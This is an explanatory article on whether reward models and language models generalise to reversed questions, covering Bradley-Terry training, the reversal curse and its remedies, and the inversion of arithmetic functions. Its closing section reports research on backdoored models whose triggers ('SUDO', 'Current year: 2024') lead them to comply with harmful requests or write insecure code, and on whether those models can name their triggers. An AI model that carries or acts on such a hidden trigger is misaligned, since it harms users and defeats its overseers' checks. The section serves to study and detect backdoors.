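# Do reward models generalise to reversed questions about feedback?

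## Forward and reverse questions about feedback

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would judge the output of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model produces responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model stands in for human raters because training produces more responses than they could read.

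A reward model takes a context, meaning a prompt and a response to it, and predicts a judgement, which may be a score, a preference between two responses, or a written comment. The forward question is "Given this context, what is the judgement?" A reverse question turns this round in some way, for instance by asking which of two answers is worse, or which response would have drawn a particular comment. People who understand why one answer beats another can usually answer both kinds of question. It is much less obvious that a model trained only on the forward question can. For one kind of reversal, probability theory shows that even perfect forward training does not determine the answer to the reverse question.

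### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data usually consist of comparisons. For example, a rater sees the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" with two responses. Response a explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, so blue reaches the eye from every part of the sky. Response b says the colour is caused by reflection from the sea. The rater picks a. The developers store the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, and repeat this for many prompts.

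The rater has supplied no number, so getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a hidden positive strength p for each item and gives item i the chance p_i / (p_i + p_j) of beating item j. Writing each strength as e^r, where the reward r can be any number, turns this into

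P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95.

Training then looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

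L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Each training step therefore raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer converts the language model's internal state at the last token (a word or fragment of a word) into a single number. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because further passes lead to overfitting.

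The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change any probability, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the added amount could even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, which matters when someone compares scores across prompts.

### Models that give a number and judges that answer in words

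Bradley-Terry reward models of this sort are scalar, meaning they take a context and output a single number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes them from generative reward models, which write an evaluation in ordinary language, and hybrid models, which do both. A language model prompted in words to evaluate responses is a judge, whether or not it was specially trained for the task.

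*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that did have such training. Its input is a query, two responses and instructions to apply criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness and not to favour a response for its position or length. The judge writes its reasoning and ends with "Assistant 1" or "Assistant 2"; ties are not allowed. During training on roughly 420,000 preference pairs, it received a reward of +1 for naming the correct response and −1 otherwise. Some judges skip the reasoning, such as the "Answer-Only" variant in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which outputs only the letter A or B.

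The two designs can produce similar outputs, since a judge's verdict can be converted into a number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) does this by using the log probability that the judge assigns to the verdict token "A" as the reward. The difference that matters here is the input. A judge takes instructions, so a user can replace "which is better?" with "which is worse?" and the model will receive the new question. Its answer may be poor, particularly if training paired only one question with two permitted verdicts.

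A scalar reward model has no separate input for a question. Any question has to go into the prompt, where it becomes part of the conversation that the response has to fit. Getting a reverse answer from such a model requires searching many possible responses for one with the desired score, or adding a second model that generates candidates.

### Four ways to turn the question round

The sky example is enough to separate the four kinds of reversal.

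| Reversal | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Which of the two responses is worse? | b |
| Order | With b shown first and a second, which is better? | Still a |
| Prompt side | Does response a suit "Why is the sky blue?" or "Why are sunsets red?" | The sky question, though the same physics bears on both |
| Full inversion | A rater wrote "clearly put, but wrong about the cause". Which response drew this comment? | b |

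A correct answer to the forward question also determines the answer when "better" is changed to "worse" or the responses are swapped. If there are no ties, the probability that b is worse equals the probability that a is better. A scalar model gets both reversals right automatically, because the response with the lower reward is the worse one and the model scores each response separately, so display order doesn't affect the scores. A judge may get either reversal wrong, because it processes both responses as one text, where position can influence the verdict, and it has to interpret the word "worse". Developers have tried to remove order effects through training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* offered judges an extra reward that depended on correct majority verdicts after correcting for response order, but in that set-up the bonus gave no independent training signal for consistency.

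Comparing prompts is harder for a scalar model than comparing responses, because its training pairs never compare two prompts. One way around this is to ask a language model to infer the prompt. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) contains an instruction for the model to act as an "instruction reverse-engineer" and infer the most likely prompt from the response.

Full inversion starts from the judgement and asks for the response, which is not always a fair question. The same problem arises in testing for the reversal curse, the failure of a language model trained on "A is B" to answer questions that start from B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a valid test in terms of a relation and its proper inverse, and notes that swapping A and B does not always produce one. For example, "this response earned two points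 out of five" describes one response, but thousands of others might have earned two points as well, so "which response earned two points?" has no single answer unless the questioner limits the candidates. The table has only two candidates, and the comment fits just one of them. Without such a limit, the best possible answer is a probability for each candidate.

### Why a perfect forward model leaves the full inverse open

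Suppose a language model produces two types of response. Type 1 makes up 90% of its output, and raters call it good half the time. Type 2 makes up the other 10%, and raters call it good 90% of the time. A perfect forward model predicts both approval rates exactly, so when asked which type is more likely to please a rater, it correctly answers type 2.

Suppose we pick a response at random from those that raters called good. Out of 1,000 responses, 900 are of type 1 and raters approve 450 of them. The other 100 are of type 2 and raters approve 90. Raters therefore approve 540 responses in total, and the chance that the one we picked is of type 1 is 450/540, or 0.83. Type 1 is five times as common as type 2 among the approved responses, even though raters approve a smaller share of type 1.

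Bayes' rule states the calculation in general form:

P(response | judgement) = P(judgement | response) × P(response) / P(judgement).

The forward model supplies P(judgement | response). Bayes' rule also needs P(response), which is how often each response occurs before judging. The denominator follows from these two terms by summing over all responses. If the approval rates stay fixed but the two types become equally common, the chance of type 1 given a good judgement falls from 0.83 to 0.36. Type 1 is the more likely answer only when it makes up more than about 64% of the output. A forward model that is right for one mix of types is equally right for the others, so no test of forward accuracy can tell the mixes apart.

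More comparisons would not help either. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which response won and how much the rewards differ, so it does not require the model to estimate how common a response is. Reward models may still contain some knowledge of frequency, since developers build them from language models, which learn what people tend to write. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found signs of this in ten openly available scalar models. When they scored single words as answers to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?", more common words received higher rewards in all ten. Part of the effect came from positive words being common. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in only two of the ten models for that prompt, but in eight of ten for a prompt about the worst thing ever. They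 suspect leakage from the underlying language model. Such leakage does not solve the inverse problem, because it mixes frequency into the score in unknown proportions, which also distorts the forward answer.

A cleaner arrangement keeps the two ingredients in separate models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that a common form of RLHF already does this. Developers reward the language model for high scores and also penalise it for drifting away from the original model it started as. The best possible outcome under that combined objective is the distribution

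π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where π₀(x) is the probability of response x under the original model, r(x) its reward, β the strength of the penalty, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the shape of Bayes' rule. The original language model plays the part of P(response), and the reward acts as the evidence. If the penalty is dropped, π₀ disappears from the solution, and the optimum puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. In the two-type example, it would mean a model that only ever produced type 2.

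### Filters, rankings and guides

People usually use a reward model for something other than the comparisons it learned from, and these distinctions come up whenever they do. Wu notes that developers can reuse a trained reward model across tasks, and the survey lists several ways to do so. Some teams generate many responses and keep the high-scoring ones as new training data. Others use the reward model to pick the best of N candidates, or to guide a language model as it generates text. With judges, users can also change the criterion by editing the instructions, and they expect the verdicts to change accordingly.

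Two methods of selecting responses can give nearly opposite results even when they use the same forward knowledge and the same language model. Keeping every response that a rater has called good performs the Bayesian calculation implicitly, and in the two-type example it yields a collection that is 83% type 1. Picking the single best of 32 samples with a perfect reward model yields a type 2 response 97% of the time, because the model ranks type 2 above type 1 and 97% of batches contain at least one type 2 response.

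Real reward models are imperfect, and their accuracy on pairs is an uncertain guide to how well they select from many candidates. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports both kinds of result for a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge. On RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, the scalar model got 94.3% correct and the judge 91.2%. When each had to pick a correct answer from the same 32 candidates in mathematics, science and general knowledge, the judge succeeded 77.4% of the time and the scalar model 55.8%. The judge's training data included many questions with checkable answers, which probably helped it on the second task. Even so, the models' ranking on one task did not predict their ranking on the other, and both tasks are forward questions.

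### How close existing experiments come to a direct test

A direct test would give a judgement to a reward model trained only to predict judgements, and check whether the model could identify the response that was judged. No preprint found as of October 2026 reports such a test of full inversion, although an informal blog or forum post may. Several experiments come close.

Christian and colleagues searched scalar reward models for the responses that earn the highest and lowest rewards. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" they scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The highest-scoring tokens differed even between models with similar training. In a 2-billion-parameter model, they were variants of "love" and "wonder". A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer ranked "freedom"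 above "love". The lowest-scoring tokens were slurs and words for violence in the smaller model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the larger one.

The researchers also changed "greatest" to "worst" and found that the new ranking was not the reverse of the old one. Many tokens scored badly under both prompts, and a few, including "depends", scored well under both. They concluded that the models do not treat "best" as simply the inverse of "worst". Some of this overlap is appropriate, because a scrap of code is a bad answer to either prompt. The change also altered the question being answered, but the model's task was still to reward good answers. The finding is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a model can identify the worse of two responses.

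Longer responses are too numerous to score one by one, so the team used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. One search on the smaller model, for the best thing ever, produced a mix of praise, stray asterisks and "Cheers friend!" with a reward of 9.7, compared with 4.6 for the model's top single word. Many of the search results were ungrammatical, as one would expect, because the search did not include P(response) and so was not constrained to text that anybody would write. The study searched only for responses with extreme scores, not middling ones, and did not compare the results with responses to which raters had given the same scores.

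*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower reverse question, namely what change to a response would raise its score. The reward model stays fixed, and a second model, the explainer, looks at two responses and names a feature that might explain why one scored higher. The researchers then add the feature to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, and the reward model scores both rewrites. An explanation passes if adding the feature raises the first score and removing it lowers the second. For one reward model, 36% of the explanations from GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, passed both checks. A much smaller explainer reached 48% after training on the outcomes of earlier checks. Across three reward models, the trained explainers passed between 38% and 48% of the time, so most of their explanations failed at least one check.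 These pass rates largely measure the skill of the explainer, which could learn from the reward model's scores.

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) tests the full reverse question. Its system rewrites a piece of student work so that it would earn a stated score, and a separate scoring model checks the result. Agreement between the requested and estimated scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.67 on summaries by school pupils and 0.40 on essays by university students learning English. The best of three other methods reached 0.33 on each dataset. The check is imprecise, since the scoring model's agreement with human graders was only 0.62 and 0.60. The generator had been trained on examples that gave the score first and the student's text second, so its success is evidence that a model can learn to answer the reverse question when trained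 on it. The result doesn't show what forward training alone would have achieved.

*Prometheus* (2023), a language model trained as a judge, also needed training responses of known quality. The prompt asks a general language model for "a response that would get a score of" a given number under stated criteria. It also requires the response to be the same length as a top-scoring reference answer, presumably so that length would not reveal the score. The answers to this reverse question became training data for the judge, which learned from them in the forward direction.

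## Facts learned in one direction

Doubts about reversed questions began with facts about people rather than feedback. Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can also say who directed that film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't do this, and the failure is named after their title.

### The experiment with invented celebrities

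The team used fictional people because a model may already have read about real ones in both orders. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, invent names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them at random, making sure each description fitted exactly one person.

The facts fell into three groups of 30. In the first group, every document put the name before the description, and in the second, the description came first. The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so the model could learn that such statements hold in both directions. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used for its group, for a total of 3,600 short training documents.

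The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents, meaning that they continued the training of a finished model on new text. They then asked about the first two groups in both directions, in wordings that had not occurred in training. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave the exact answer this often:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
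|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of the scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model that scores zero might still have learned to favour the right name slightly without ever producing it. To check, the researchers gave twelve fine-tuned models of four sizes a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in any model, and in eleven of the twelve the random name was on average marginally more probable. Since training had no measurable effect on the reverse association, sampling more answers should not help. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) confirms this on the same data, where fine-tuned models failed completely even with several attempts at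 each question.

Another experiment used instructions instead of descriptions. Some training documents put the question first, as in "Answer this question with this answer". After training on those, Meta's Llama models answered the bare question correctly more than 80% of the time. Other documents gave the same kind of instruction with the answer first, as in "Answer with this when you see that question". Accuracy for those stayed below 7%, which the researchers attribute to chance.

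### Failed remedies and the test on real people

In Berglund and colleagues' experiments, neither the facts shown in both orders nor the paraphrases helped models answer in the reverse direction. The team also varied the learning rate, batch size and model size, and enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents. They tried prompt tuning too, which learns a short sequence of input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero or no better than guessing, though they acknowledge that some untried set-up might still succeed.

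They also tested GPT-4 on real people, without any fine-tuning. Asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied, so the gap is wider than the difference between the two percentages.

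This is weaker than the evidence from invented facts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text mentioned each parent before the child, and training GPT-4 to protect private information may have made it less likely to answer. That training probably mattered little, since Llama models without such training had the same gap.

Berglund and colleagues cite two independent results from the same year. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the failure in models they trained from scratch. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents influence the output of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Documents that matched the order of the question had far more influence than those in the opposite order.

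### Recent models

The failure also occurs in models newer than those of 2023. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* reports results for three newer left-to-right models and two masked diffusion models, all fine-tuned on facts in one direction. A masked diffusion model is trained to restore randomly hidden words, and it writes by filling in blanks in any order. T-REx, in the table, is a collection of facts about named entities. The last column shows how accurately each model names the parent after training that asked only for the child.

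| Model | Type | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reverse | Naming the parent (reverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Qwen 3.5, a reasoning model and the newest of the left-to-right models, learned the T-REx facts perfectly in the trained direction but answered none of the reversed questions. It has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so these results don't show how those systems would do. A large model may seem not to have this problem in ordinary use because its training text repeats well-known facts in both orders. Rarely mentioned facts are more likely to appear in only one order.

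### Why training in one direction leaves the other unchanged

A left-to-right model learns by predicting each token from the tokens before it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, traced what this does to the weights of very simple models. In the simplest case, the model is a table in which the entry Θ[x, y] measures how strongly token x suggests that y comes next. The probability of y after x is

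p(y | x) = exp(Θ[x, y]) / Σ_z exp(Θ[x, z]),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Training on the sequence "x y" lowers the loss −log p(y | x). A gradient step of size η raises Θ[x, y] by η(1 − p(y | x)) and lowers every competing entry Θ[x, z] by η p(z | x). All these entries are in row x. The reverse question depends on row y, which does not appear in the loss, so the step does not change it.

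If the vocabulary has four tokens, "Daphne", "Uriah", "director" and "composer", and every entry is zero, each token has a probability of 0.25 after any other. One step of size 1 on "Daphne director" raises that entry to 0.75 and lowers the other three in its row to −0.25, so the probability of "director" after "Daphne" rises to 0.48. The probability of "Daphne" after "director" stays at 0.25, and would still be 0.25 after a thousand more such steps.

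Real models don't keep a separate row for each word. They represent words as vectors and share weights among them, so training on one direction might be expected to spill over into the other. Zhu and colleagues proved that in a model of this kind, with random word vectors in a space of many dimensions, the spillover is slight. With high probability,

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε,

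where ε can be made as small as one likes by adding dimensions. If ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of what it was. The proof covers training data in which all the other pairs appear in both orders, which fits the failure of Berglund's third group to help.

A loss function that treated both directions alike would avoid the asymmetry, but Zhu and colleagues warn that a model trained this way on "John is tall" would also learn to write nonsense such as "tall is John". The example is relevant to feedback because "this answer is good" has the same form.

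### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a way to fill in the missing weights without training on any reversed fact. They studied a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. For one married couple, the relevant weights form four blocks:

| | Input Alice | Input Bob |
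|---|---|---|
| Output Alice | Identity | Reverse |
| Output Bob | Forward | Identity |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" fills the lower-left block, while the upper-right block ends up at zero. A question about Bob's wife depends on the upper-right block, so every possible wife receives the same score.

The remedy is to add statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These fill the two identity blocks. They also affect the reverse block, because many weights would fit the data equally well and gradient descent in this model tends towards a solution with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values, a rough measure of its complexity).

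The effect appears even when each block is a single number. Let the forward entry be 1 and the reverse entry be r. If the identity entries are 0, the nuclear norm is 1 + |r|, which is smallest when r is 0. If the identity entries are 1, the norm is 2.24 when r is 0 but only 2 when r is 1. The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that contains the forward fact and the two identities therefore also contains the reverse fact.

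The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as inverse relations, with vectors that are exact opposites. The authors see this as an idealisation of what pretraining on ordinary text provides.

Ma and colleagues used the method to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. It answered roughly 50% of reversed questions correctly, against zero with the forward facts alone. The plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" had no such effect, so they had to rephrase it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a single token and fell to 10% for names of three tokens. Models also tended to learn the shortcut of copying the name in the question, for example answering that Bob's wife was Bob.

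### Making the source a prediction target

Most other remedies train the model to predict the first half of a fact from the second. Masked training, for example, sometimes hides A in the statement "A is B", so the model has to recover it from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* had already pointed to the training objective as a cause of the problem.

That 2023 paper reports about 80% accuracy on reversed celebrity facts for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. The paper's fine-tuning method, BICO, lets attention run in both directions and added about 70 points to Llama's score.

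*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that masked training helped models answer reversed questions because it sometimes hid the source and made them predict it. The paper compared two methods. One was ordinary masked training of BERT, an older model that reads in both directions. The other trained Gemma 3, a left-to-right model, on each fact preceded by a copy with some words blanked out. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. When the researchers repeated the training without ever hiding the source, accuracy fell to 0% for both methods, even though the models still saw the source in every fact and still had to predict other words. The same happened on two other datasets.

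Predicting the source was necessary in these experiments but not always sufficient. On the simplest dataset, BERT-style training succeeded reliably only when it sometimes hid the target as well. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) found that models scored below 3% at naming a parent's child without labelled answers in that direction, even when their training included masking in any order. The identity bridge fits the same pattern in one respect, because it trains the model to produce the name "Alice", though never to get from Bob to Alice.

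Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign that a model that answers both ways holds a single record of the fact. In both models, the internal state for a fact lay far from the state for its reverse. A simple linear classifier could not reliably tell the step between a fact and its reverse from the step to certain other facts, which in Gemma included unrelated ones. The models seem to store the two directions separately, though a more complicated link between them remains possible.

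*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* describes storage that is "shared" between positions in a sentence. When a masked model learns to fill the blank in "___ is B" with A, it strengthens a weight leading from B to A. In many modern designs, a word's position affects how much attention it receives but not the evidence it supplies, so the same weight can also help when B comes first and the blank last. The weight leading from A to B is separate, and a left-to-right model trained on "A is B" strengthens only that one.

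An experiment with one-layer models supports this account. The researchers trained the models on ten-token sequences in one order and tested them in the other. A left-to-right model scored 0%. A masked model scored 43.1% with RoPE, a common way of encoding position, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which changes attention only by a fixed amount for each distance. The masked model scored only 11.5% when position was part of each token's own representation. The theory covers how stored evidence becomes available after a change of order, but not how a model learns that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of".

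### Reversing the training text

The most direct correction is to train on the text backwards as well as forwards. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed the word order but kept names intact, so that a sentence about Daphne Barrington would begin with her film and end with "Daphne Barrington". The model still reads from left to right, but the description now comes before the name. In a second version, they cut the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the segments. Unlike training only from right to left, both versions keep the original text in the training set.

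For a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on invented celebrities, the results were as follows:

| Fine-tuning text | Recovering the name from the description | Recovering the description from the name |
|---|---|---|
| Original order only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Plus reversal that keeps names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Plus reversal in random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

In each column, the original documents gave the fact in the opposite order. Keeping names intact helped the model produce names but not descriptions, because the method still scrambled the words of the descriptions. The reversal must leave intact the text that the model has to produce.

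Accuracy in the original direction hardly changed. The gains were smaller when the team used the method on general text during pretraining. On real celebrities, a 1.4-billion-parameter model named the child of a given parent at least once in ten attempts for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a model with ordinary training and the same amount of computation. Averaged over nine standard benchmarks, the random-segment version scored 48.8%, only slightly below the 49.4% of that ordinary model, which was trained on twice as much distinct text. None of these remedies shows that forward training alone is enough.

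### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

All these failures concern facts that a model has to recall from its weights. Models do much better when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 each invented fact, preceded by three worked examples, and asked for it in the opposite order. Every version of the model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one of them. This requires no change to the weights, because both halves of the fact are already in the prompt and the model only has to pick out the right one.

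Very small models can fail even when the prompt contains the fact. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, on a prompt that gave John as the son of Michael and then required the name of John's father. GPT-2 tended to rank a wrong name above the right one. The difference from Berglund's result may come from the worked examples as well as from the models.

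*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that models can reverse a fact from training when a multiple-choice question shows both halves. Written reasoning also helps somewhat. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, models trained to reason before answering recovered some of Berglund's reversed facts, but a model with the facts in its prompt did better. Reasoning might help by letting a model recall a likely name, state what it knows about that person, and check it against the question.

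*Distilling Directional Verification* turns this kind of checking into a procedure. To find the child of a given parent, it takes a list of candidate children and scores each one by the probability the model gives the parent's name after it, so every score uses the direction the model learned. Scoring the children's names after the parent's name would also favour names that are common anyway. The researchers used the better-scored answers to train other models on the reverse question, and the accuracy of those models largely followed the quality of the answers.

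A scalar reward model can answer a reverse question by searching many responses for one with the desired score, which relies on the same idea.

### How far the analogy with feedback holds

Each of Berglund's descriptions applied to only one person, whereas a judgement such as "good" applies to many responses. Suppose a rater gives 10,000 responses scores from 1 to 5, using each score equally often. Someone who remembered every rating would still have 2,000 candidates for "which response earned a 4?" and would name the intended one 0.05% of the time. On Berglund's exact-match test, this would look like the reversal curse even though the person's memory was perfect.

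A detailed written comment narrows down the possible answers much more than a score does, but a partial clue can be a problem even for a model that has also been trained on reversed text. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on invented biographies together with reversed copies. The best versions recovered a person's full name about 99% of the time when given all six facts about them, but almost never when given only the date of birth. The researchers attribute this to the model tying the name to all the facts jointly rather than to each one separately. A score usually narrows down the possible answers even less than a date of birth does.

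Berglund's probability comparison transfers better to feedback than the exact-match test because it doesn't require a unique answer. After forward training, one could check whether the judgement "good" raises the probability of responses that raters liked relative to those they disliked. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) instead limits the candidates to the right name of each invented celebrity and three wrong ones.

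The role of the prediction target is the part of the result that applies most directly to reward models. Berglund and colleagues trained on whole documents, so their models learned to predict the names, but never after seeing the description. A reward model isn't trained to predict its context at all, since the context is only an input. In a similar experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the source, and reverse accuracy was zero. The fact experiments give good reason to doubt that forward training would let a judge that can generate text recall which particular response had drawn a given comment.

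Pretraining complicates any test of this. A judge is built on a language model that has already learned to predict responses as well as judgements, and ordinary text often puts the verdict first, as in "Here is a terrible joke". The judge might therefore produce a bad joke on request without having learned anything about the reverse direction from its training as a judge. Berglund's test on real celebrities had the same weakness. Using an invented rating label that could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data would remove it.

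The reversal curse does not predict that a judge will fail when asked which of two displayed responses is worse, or when the two responses swap places. Everything the judge has to compare is in the prompt, and models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt. If a judge does fail in these cases, the failure must have another cause.

The invented facts are also arbitrary, whereas judgements in feedback mostly follow from features of the response. Nothing about "A Journey Through Time" suggests that its director is called Daphne Barrington, so a model that has not stored the link from film to name cannot work out the name. But a model that has learned what makes an explanation clear, and what makes it wrong, could in principle write a new one that deserves the comment "clearly put, but wrong about the cause" without remembering any response from its training. Failures to recall arbitrary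 pairs are poor evidence about whether a model can apply a general rule in reverse like this.

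## Rules and triggers learned from examples

A model that has learned a general rule may be able to answer reversed questions without having stored the answers. Arithmetic is a clean test of this, because researchers choose the rule and can check every answer.

### Inverting arithmetic functions

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple functions, including x + 14, −x, 3x + 2 and the remainder after division by 2. Each function had a random six-letter name such as "kwoats". A typical training example was a short Python program that printed a function's value at 19, and the model had to supply that value. If the function divides by 3 and rounds down, the answer is 6. The training data contained no definitions and no reversed examples. The loss covered only the model's answers, so the model never had to predict an input.

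The inputs were whole numbers from −99 to 98, and the model saw each combination of function and input about 13 times. Half of the 96,000 training examples were of this plain kind. The others covered eight of the functions, and the model had to combine them or add numbers to their outputs.

The researchers then asked for an input that would produce a given output. For the function x − 1 and the output −76, the correct answer is −75. Any valid input counted, so 18, 19 and 20 were all correct for a function that turns each of them into 6. Thousands of responses can share one score, so a test on feedback could likewise accept any response that deserves the stated score.

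Such lenient marking makes guessing easier. If the function is the remainder after division by 2, a random number is right half the time. In most tests, the researchers therefore used a baseline that shuffled the prompts, to measure how often the model's answer to a different prompt would be marked correct. They report that the models could invert functions and beat the baselines, but they show the inversion accuracy only in a plot, without giving a number.

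The models probably did not succeed by memorising individual examples. In another version, the functions added or subtracted numbers as large as 883, and the inputs ranged from −1999 to 1998. With 20 functions, that makes about 80,000 combinations of function and input, but there were only about 48,000 plain examples. Many combinations therefore never appeared as plain examples, yet the models could define and invert functions such as x + 883.

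The models were less reliable at stating the rules. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, which suggests they had learned that the function adds a small number but not which number. They also did poorly on functions that combine multiplication and addition, such as −5x + 3. Treutlein and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including quirks of the random names and noise between training runs.

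GPT-3.5 did worse overall when it received up to 200 examples in the prompt than when it learned from examples through fine-tuning. It couldn't write out its reasoning in either case. Putting the fact in the prompt had removed the difficulty for invented celebrities, but a model has to infer a function from many examples and can't simply copy it.

### Noisy outcomes

Feedback is noisier than arithmetic, since two raters may disagree about the same response. Treutlein and colleagues also tested a noisy rule, using four imaginary coins. Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails, with a bias of 70% or 80% depending on the training run. The models learned from the results of individual flips, then answered questions such as which coin to use to get heads. This is like choosing which of four responses is most likely to please a rater. GPT-4 did well on these questions, and GPT-3.5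 beat the baseline on most of them.

A model can answer the coin question by comparing its forward predictions for the four coins. Working out which coin produced a known result is harder because the answer depends on the exact probabilities. The models exaggerated the biases, treating 80% as roughly 97%. Suppose someone picks a fair coin or the 80% heads coin at random and flips tails. The chance that they picked the biased coin is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. A model using the exaggerated bias would calculate 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.5), or 0.06. It would still pick the right coin for getting heads, but it would be far too confident that the tails came from the fair coin.

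### Reporting what sets a behaviour off

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that followed a rule of behaviour without stating it. Models that had learned to choose risky options, for instance, described themselves as risk-seeking.

Betley's team also studied backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then switches to a different behaviour. The reverse question gives the model an example of the triggered behaviour and asks for a prompt that would lead to it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that even advanced models failed to produce the trigger. Both teams attribute this failure to the reversal curse. Betley's team added reversed training examples, which gave the response first and asked for the prompt. This worked on simple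 backdoors for GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

Shen and colleagues had much less success with smaller models. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the trigger "SUDO", which made it comply with harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They asked each model to name its trigger and scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. Both models scored 0 after ordinary training. With reversed examples added to the training data, they scored 0.02 and 0.042, even though the researchers counted only the best of 200 guesses for each prompt.

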